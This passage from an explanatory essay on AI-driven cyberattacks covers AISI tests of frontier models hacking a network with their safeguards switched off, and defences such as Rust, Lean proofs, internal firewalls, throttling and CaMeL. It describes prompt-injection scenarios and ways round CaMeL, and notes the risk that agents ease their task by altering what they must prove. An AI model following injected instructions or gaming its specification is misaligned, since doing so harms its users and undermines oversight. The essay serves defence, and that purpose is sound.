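The five hours in Constantin's headline refer to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. According to AISI, both Astra models did original research during the attack, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

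Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the test's limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. It had also mistakenly given them extra access to internal systems at the start, so they began much like an intruder who already has a foothold, though without any passwords. The network had no cloud systems or real users. Most importantly for reactive security, it had automatic controls but no security team to notice the intruder and respond.

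A model that experiments for 15 hours would probably set off many alerts, so a fast team would have had time to respond. But Capita took 58 hours to quarantine one laptop, and in that time GPT-6.2 Astra could have solved Zero Energy three times at its median speed.

Twelve successes in 12 runs also leave some doubt about reliability, because a true success rate of 78% on this network would still produce 12 in a row about one time in 20. All 12 runs attacked the same network. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, used real, off-the-shelf software and hardware instead. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model did much better than its predecessor on easy, medium and hard challenges, but neither solved any in the top class, Elite. AISI, however, regards its own result as a minimum, because passing one test doesn't show the most a model can do.

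The cost matters as much as the skill. At $168 per attempt, a criminal who earned $50,000 from a success would break even with one success in about 300 attempts. This excludes the cost of getting a foothold and of turning access into money, which is still hard. But it suggests that attackers are becoming able to scale skilled intrusions into whole networks, long the clearest example of an attack that doesn't scale.

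AISI's shorter tests show the same acceleration. AISI uses them to estimate the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, managed tasks of about 16 minutes. At a doubling every 4.7 months, models would take 23 months to get from there to eight-hour tasks. Mythos Preview, released about seven months after Sonnet 4.5, solved all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Six tasks are too few to establish a new trend, and AISI has only a few human timings for them.

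### Who can use these models

The strongest models aren't freely available to attackers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) places Astra in the company's highest category of cyber risk, Critical. A model in this category can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore requires stronger safeguards, and it gives only vetted security specialists a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer requests, according to Thesis9.

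Models that anyone can download have no such gatekeeper, because users can remove the safeguards. In 2025, these open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones in AISI's cyber tests. The gap was smaller in 2026, but AISI warned that open models might not match the latest jumps as quickly. If they do catch up that quickly, attackers could run a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra on their own machines before the end of 2027.

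Criminals are already using AI in their attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, though it gives no count. Attackers combine hacking software that security testers built for their own work with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. Two months earlier, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

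The NCSC's David Chismon expects defenders to adopt AI more slowly than attackers, and quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' are political. The approvals that slow containment are one such political problem. But the NCSC also found that the attacks since September used no new weaknesses, and that the agents' tools gave attackers only what they could already get. The agents exploit old gaps faster and more cheaply, so an organisation that had already closed those gaps would not have had to respond faster than the agents.

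## Protection that does not wait for detection

An organisation that closes such gaps before an attack doesn't have to respond faster than the attacker's agents. Prevention by design lowers one of the quantities in the earlier calculations. Safer programming languages and mathematical proofs reduce the number of flaws, which lowers the attack rate *a*. Separated networks and narrow privileges limit what an intruder can reach from one machine. Limits on new connections reduce *β*, the rate at which an infected machine infects others. Barth's theorem about reactive defenders doesn't cover these changes.

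### Languages that rule out memory errors

Most operating systems are written largely in C and C++. Programs in these languages can write past the end of the memory set aside for them or keep using memory they have already given up, and attackers can often use such errors to take control of the machine. Rust, a newer language, prevents most of these errors. Its compiler rejects code that might misuse memory, and the finished program stops if it tries to read or write outside a list, so a mistake that would have let an attacker in causes a crash at worst.

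Google has been writing new parts of Android in Rust for several years. The Hacker News (2025) reports that memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 by 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 they made up less than 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time, compared with an industry norm of about 70%.

Google found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. Its older C and C++ code has had about 1,000 per million. One flaw is too few for a precise estimate, but even if five more remain undiscovered, the density in Rust would still be about 800 times lower. The comparison favours Rust because people have had much longer to look for flaws in the old code.

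Rust also does not seem to slow Google's programmers down. Vander Stoep compared Rust and C++ changes of similar size by Google's own Android programmers. The Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review, and programmers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Some of this difference may be because programmers use Rust for new components, while many C++ changes have to fit into old ones.

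The one flaw was in CrabbyAVIF, a program that reads images. It was in a block of code marked "unsafe", where programmers may do things the compiler can't check, such as communicating directly with hardware. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in such blocks. Google fixed the flaw before release. Attackers couldn't have used it on most devices anyway, because Android's memory manager puts forbidden zones around large pieces of data, and a program that writes into one crashes.

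Memory safety doesn't prevent other kinds of mistakes. The dental practice's upload form would still accept programs even if its maker had written it in Rust.

### Proofs that cover every input

Formal verification can rule out any kind of mistake that someone can describe. An engineer writes a specification, such as "the server never runs an uploaded file", and proves mathematically that the code satisfies it. Unlike a test, which tries only some inputs, the proof covers all of them. A proof checker such as Lean confirms each step.

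Until recently, formal verification was too expensive for almost all software. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives the example of seL4, a small operating system kernel that researchers finished verifying in 2009. The verification took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

AI changed this in 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs cover the compiled code that a computer runs, so compiler errors can't undermine them. They total 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026). That is 900 times the length of the seL4 proof, although length is a poor measure of difficulty when a machine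 writes the proofs.

In November, Google DeepMind verified the code that encrypts messages in Signal. Its AI agents proved, among other things, that someone who steals a user's current keys can't use them to read earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof according to *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), though the company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives "over three million".

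The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that the proof checker can't verify. These contain the specifications and a description of how the processor works. People still have to check them, but there is only one such line for every 250 lines of proof. The proofs also don't cover malware that reads messages from the screen of an infected phone, because the specifications concern only the encrypted exchange.

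A smaller project shows where the bugs go. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a program for compressing files, and proved it correct. One of their main theorems is that, for any data under a gigabyte,

decompress(compress(data)) = data.

This theorem alone would allow a useless program. If "compress" and "decompress" both returned their input unchanged, the equation would hold, but no file would get smaller.

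The April 2026 post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a programmer set a Claude agent to attack lean-zip. The agent ran about 106 million tests with altered files and found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it found two bugs outside the proofs. One was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives, which had no proofs. A 156-byte file could crash it by giving its size as several exabytes.

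The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + *n* bytes of memory. If a file gives its size as 2^64 − 1, the largest number the runtime can represent, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes but may write far more. Every version of Lean 4 had this bug at the time.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians, recommends further tests before anyone relies on Lean code written by AI. Lean has had a soundness bug, an error that can let a proof checker accept a false proof. DeepMind reduced a related risk by having people guide the writing of the specifications and limiting its other agents to the proofs, so those agents could not make their task easier by changing what they had to prove.

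### Limiting what a break-in reaches

A remaining flaw does less damage if an attacker who exploits it cannot get from that machine to others. The simplest measures are safe default settings, such as those the Cyber Resilience Act will require. For example, a different factory password for each device would have stopped Mirai.

Inside an office network, an intruder usually looks for passwords that work on other machines. When somebody logs in to a Windows computer remotely, Windows may keep a scrambled form of their password in memory, which many systems accept in place of the password itself. An intruder on an employee's laptop can therefore wait for an IT administrator to log in to it, copy the scrambled password and use it on a server.

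Hutchins's MalwareTech post recommends several defences that block this route:

- Credential Guard, a Windows feature, keeps these secrets in a separate protected area that the rest of the operating system can't read.
- Windows LAPS gives each machine its own local administrator password, so one stolen password no longer opens every machine.
- Administrators with control over the whole network never use those accounts to log in to employees' machines.
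- Firewalls inside the network stop machines from connecting to one another unless they need to.

Hutchins also suggests testing these defences by giving friendly hackers an employee's machine and password, then seeing how far they get and whether they can reach anything valuable. The test is based on the assumption that somebody will get in eventually.

In the epidemic model, if internal firewalls cut the number of links per machine from 50 to 5, defenders have ten days instead of 24 hours to repair each machine before a worm can persist. But a server that every machine needs can cancel nearly all of this gain. In the earlier example of a million machines that all connect to one server, cutting the other links from 50 to 5 reduces the network's effective connectivity only from about 1,025 to 1,003, so defenders also have to protect the server.

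Hutchins argues from long experience and gives no measurements of how many intrusions these defences stop. Hutchins also acknowledges that companies put them off because the work takes time, costs money and disrupts the business. An IT administrator who used to fix any machine with one account now needs several, and someone has to find out which machines need to communicate before a firewall blocks traffic between them.

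Narrow privileges also can't protect what a user legitimately needs. A receptionist at the dental practice has to read patients' messages, so anyone who takes over the receptionist's account can read them too.

### Slowing every machine a little

In 2002 Matthew Williamson of Hewlett-Packard's laboratories proposed a way to slow worms without recognising them. His paper *Throttling Viruses* notes that an infected machine tries to connect to as many different machines as possible, while an ordinary one makes few new contacts and mostly returns to familiar ones. Limiting new contacts therefore hardly affects normal use but greatly slows a fast worm.

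Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, built such a limit. A machine could connect freely to the five addresses it had most recently used. Connections to any other address went into a queue, and the throttle released one address each second. If the queue reached 100 connections, the throttle blocked all further ones.

The delay applies to every machine, whether or not anyone suspects an infection. Slammer sent about 4,000 copies a second from each infected machine. If every machine had been limited to one new address a second, infections would have doubled about every 9 hours instead of every 8.5 seconds. To stop the worm, defenders would have had to clean each infected machine within about 14 hours instead of 12 seconds.

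Blocking all connections when the queue gets too long is a form of detection, but a very quick one. In tests, the throttle cut off the Nimda worm after 0.25 seconds, when only one connection had got out, and Slammer after 0.02 seconds.

The throttle stops a machine from infecting others but doesn't protect the machine itself, so it works only if nearly everyone has it. Twycross and Williamson released Nimda on a network of 16 machines. Without throttles, it infected all of them in just over 20 minutes. Putting throttles on a quarter or half of the machines made little difference. With throttles on three-quarters, Nimda infected about half the machines in the same time, and with throttles on all of them it didn't spread. Because a throttle mainly protects strangers, the incentive to install one is weak, as it is for updating TV boxes. Makers or network operators would therefore have to build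 it in.

Early trials with users found no noticeable slowdown. But those trials are more than twenty years old, and a modern web page may load material from dozens of addresses at once, so a laptop would now need looser limits. The limits could stay strict for a camera that needs to contact only its maker's server.

A worm can also avoid the limit by making new contacts more slowly than once a second, or by spreading through a hub, as ChainDrop did through npm. The throttle does not stop a camera from flooding one hospital with traffic either, because it does not limit repeated connections to the same address.

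A similar limit might slow infections among AI agents. If the hijacked agent in the earlier example could message only 20 others a day instead of 200, defenders would have five days to clean each agent instead of 12 hours.

### Agents that can't take orders from what they read

CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025 to stop prompt injection, uses one model to decide what to do and another to read outside text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give an example in which an agent has to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the message "Meeting at 3pm". CaMeL handles this in three steps:

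1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program: read the channel, extract Bob's address, send the message to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It gives the channel's messages to a second model, which has no tools and may return only an email address.
3. The interpreter labels the address as coming from an untrusted source and checks the security rules before it sends anything.

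Suppose an attacker writes in the channel that the agent should forward all the user's files to Eve. The model that plans the actions never reads this message, and the second model, which does read it, can't forward anything. The attacker could instead give Eve's address as Bob's new one. The second model may then return Eve's address, but a rule against sending messages to addresses from untrusted sources stops the interpreter from using it.

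The same rule stops the message even when the address really is Bob's, because the interpreter can't distinguish the two cases. The user then has to supply or confirm the address. Nikolaou and colleagues tried CaMeL on the 97 harmless tasks in AgentDojo, a test for office, banking and travel agents. They also tried CaMeLoT, an extension that checks the whole plan before the agent acts. Both systems blocked 17 of the tasks.

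*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent, but later tests found considerable losses. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, ran it with 15 models that anyone can download, most of them small. They compared it with their own simpler design, CapLite:

| Protection | Harmless tasks completed | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Tokens per task |
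|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 0 | 17,100 |

(Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and they largely determine the cost of running it.)

CaMeL lost so many tasks partly because small models are bad at writing the program it needs. With one model, the program failed to run in 68% of cases. CapLite instead has the model list the actions that change something, such as payments and messages, before it reads any outside text. Ordinary software then allows an action only if the recipient, amount or other target appears word for word in the user's request. In the example, CapLite would prompt the user to confirm Bob's address. CapLite doesn't control the wording of a message or the agent's final answer, so an attacker can still put false information into either.

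CaMeL reduces task success less for stronger models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested it in systems where one agent delegates work to others. On a set of industrial tasks, it reduced task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, applying CaMeL to each agent separately cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. The remaining attacks worked because text that one agent treats as untrusted data can reach the next agent as part of its instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore also kept instructions and data apart in the messages between agents, and no attack in the test succeeded after that. This lowered task success by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest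 models.

The test can't show how much CaMeL adds for the best models, since GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without it. The attacks were fixed, though, and attackers who adapt to a model usually do much better. CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

Running CaMeL also takes longer. *AttriGuard* (2026), which proposes a competing defence, measured it at 165 and 105 seconds per task with two models, compared with 11 and 14 seconds without protection. The delay is a problem for an agent that talks to customers, though hardly for one that answers email overnight.

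Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, list other gaps in *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025). CaMeL trusts whatever the user types, so an attacker can get past it by persuading the user to paste in a malicious request. It can also leak secrets indirectly. If a plan loads a web page a secret number of times, whoever runs the website can learn the number by counting the visits in its access log. A large company must also write and maintain rules for hundreds of tools, and users who have to confirm too many actions start approving them without reading.

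### Permissions that expire

An agent that needs a permission for two minutes often keeps it for months. Huang, Narajala and colleagues argue in *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) that agents should receive permissions that cover a single task and expire when it ends. For example, the dental practice's insurance helper might get permission to read one patient's file for ten minutes.

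Unlike revocation, expiry doesn't depend on anybody noticing a problem. If an attacker steals a ten-minute permission at a random moment, it will work for five more minutes on average, even if nobody discovers the theft. A stolen password that works until defenders detect the intruder would last 14 days at Mandiant's median dwell time, or about 4,000 times as long.

A five-minute permission still leaves time for a fast attack, since the criminals who phoned employees for access stole data from online software in less time than that. The permission must therefore also be narrow, so that a thief can get only one patient's file.

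An expiry date achieves nothing if a hijacked agent can renew its own permission automatically. Before renewing a permission, the system that issues it has to check something the agent doesn't control, such as whether the patient's insurance form is still unfinished.

As with short-lived credentials, a system has to keep issuing new permissions. Huang and colleagues warn that this can overwhelm existing systems, though they don't measure the load. If the issuing system fails, every agent with a ten-minute permission stops working within ten minutes. An attacker who controls it can issue permissions for anything.

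### Whether prevention scales better

Prevention has an advantage in a growing network because a safe default setting or a rule against running uploaded files protects each new copy without extra work, while every extra agent produces more alerts for someone to check. But without faster repair, prevention has to be very effective. If the network grows fiftyfold and repair takes as long as before, defenders must prevent 98% of break-ins to keep the number of compromised endpoints constant. They can achieve the same result by preventing 90% and making repairs five times as fast.

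Old systems limit how quickly prevention can spread. If every device sold from tomorrow is safe and owners replace an eighth of the old ones each year, about half of today's devices will still be in use after five years. If the network also grows by 13% a year, they will make up 28% of it. Growth helps prevention here because the new endpoints arrive with the new design. AI agents could change over much faster than devices, since a copy that runs for 30 seconds gets the latest rules the next time it starts.

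Replacing old software is harder. According to the Android Open Source Project's documentation, over 70% of Android's code isn't memory-safe, and rewriting all of it is infeasible. Still, Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities fell much faster than programmers could replace the old code. Programmers kept fixing flaws in that code while adding few new ones elsewhere.

Owners may also decide that a restriction costs more than it saves. In the earlier example, attackers hijacked each agent about once in 2,700 years. If a hijacking costs the dental practice $50,000, the average loss is five cents a day. Suppose a design like CaMeL makes the agent fail at 13 more tasks in every 100. If the agent handles 60 emails a day, staff have to deal with about eight more themselves, which might cost $8 of their time. Attacks would have to be 160 times as common, or cause far more damage, before the protection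 saved the practice money. All these figures are invented except the loss in task success, but they show why an owner might switch off a defence that works. The owner also has no reason to count the harm that a hijacked agent does to other people.

Finally, designs contain mistakes, and a mistake in a widely used design affects everyone who relies on it. Lean's runtime bug was in every Lean 4 program, including those with correct proofs. CaMeL protected single agents, but researchers found a way to attack systems made of several agents. In each case, someone had to find the mistake by testing and then fix it, so defenders who use prevention still have to react to flaws, though to fewer of them.

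### Restrictions that make attacks visible

A good restriction can also make detection easier, because few harmless programs run into it. In Twycross and Williamson's observations of ordinary users, the queue for new connections rarely held more than a handful, so a queue of 100 was strong evidence of a worm. A camera that is only supposed to contact its maker's server looks suspicious if it tries another address. When an intruder tries to copy passwords on a machine with Credential Guard, the monitoring software can still raise an alert, but the intruder gets nothing useful.

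Forbidden zones in memory helped reveal the flaw in Google's CrabbyAVIF by making the program crash. Without them, it might have overwritten other data with no visible sign. The crash report did not clearly show that the program had written outside its memory, which delayed the engineers. Google has since improved the reports.

Restrictions also give defenders more time. In the earlier example, defenders stopped 77% of intruders who needed 20 steps of five minutes each. If separate networks and narrow privileges force intruders to take 40 steps, defenders stop 97%, even if detection and response do not improve. Against AI agents that need one minute per step, the same change raises the share stopped from zero to 65%.
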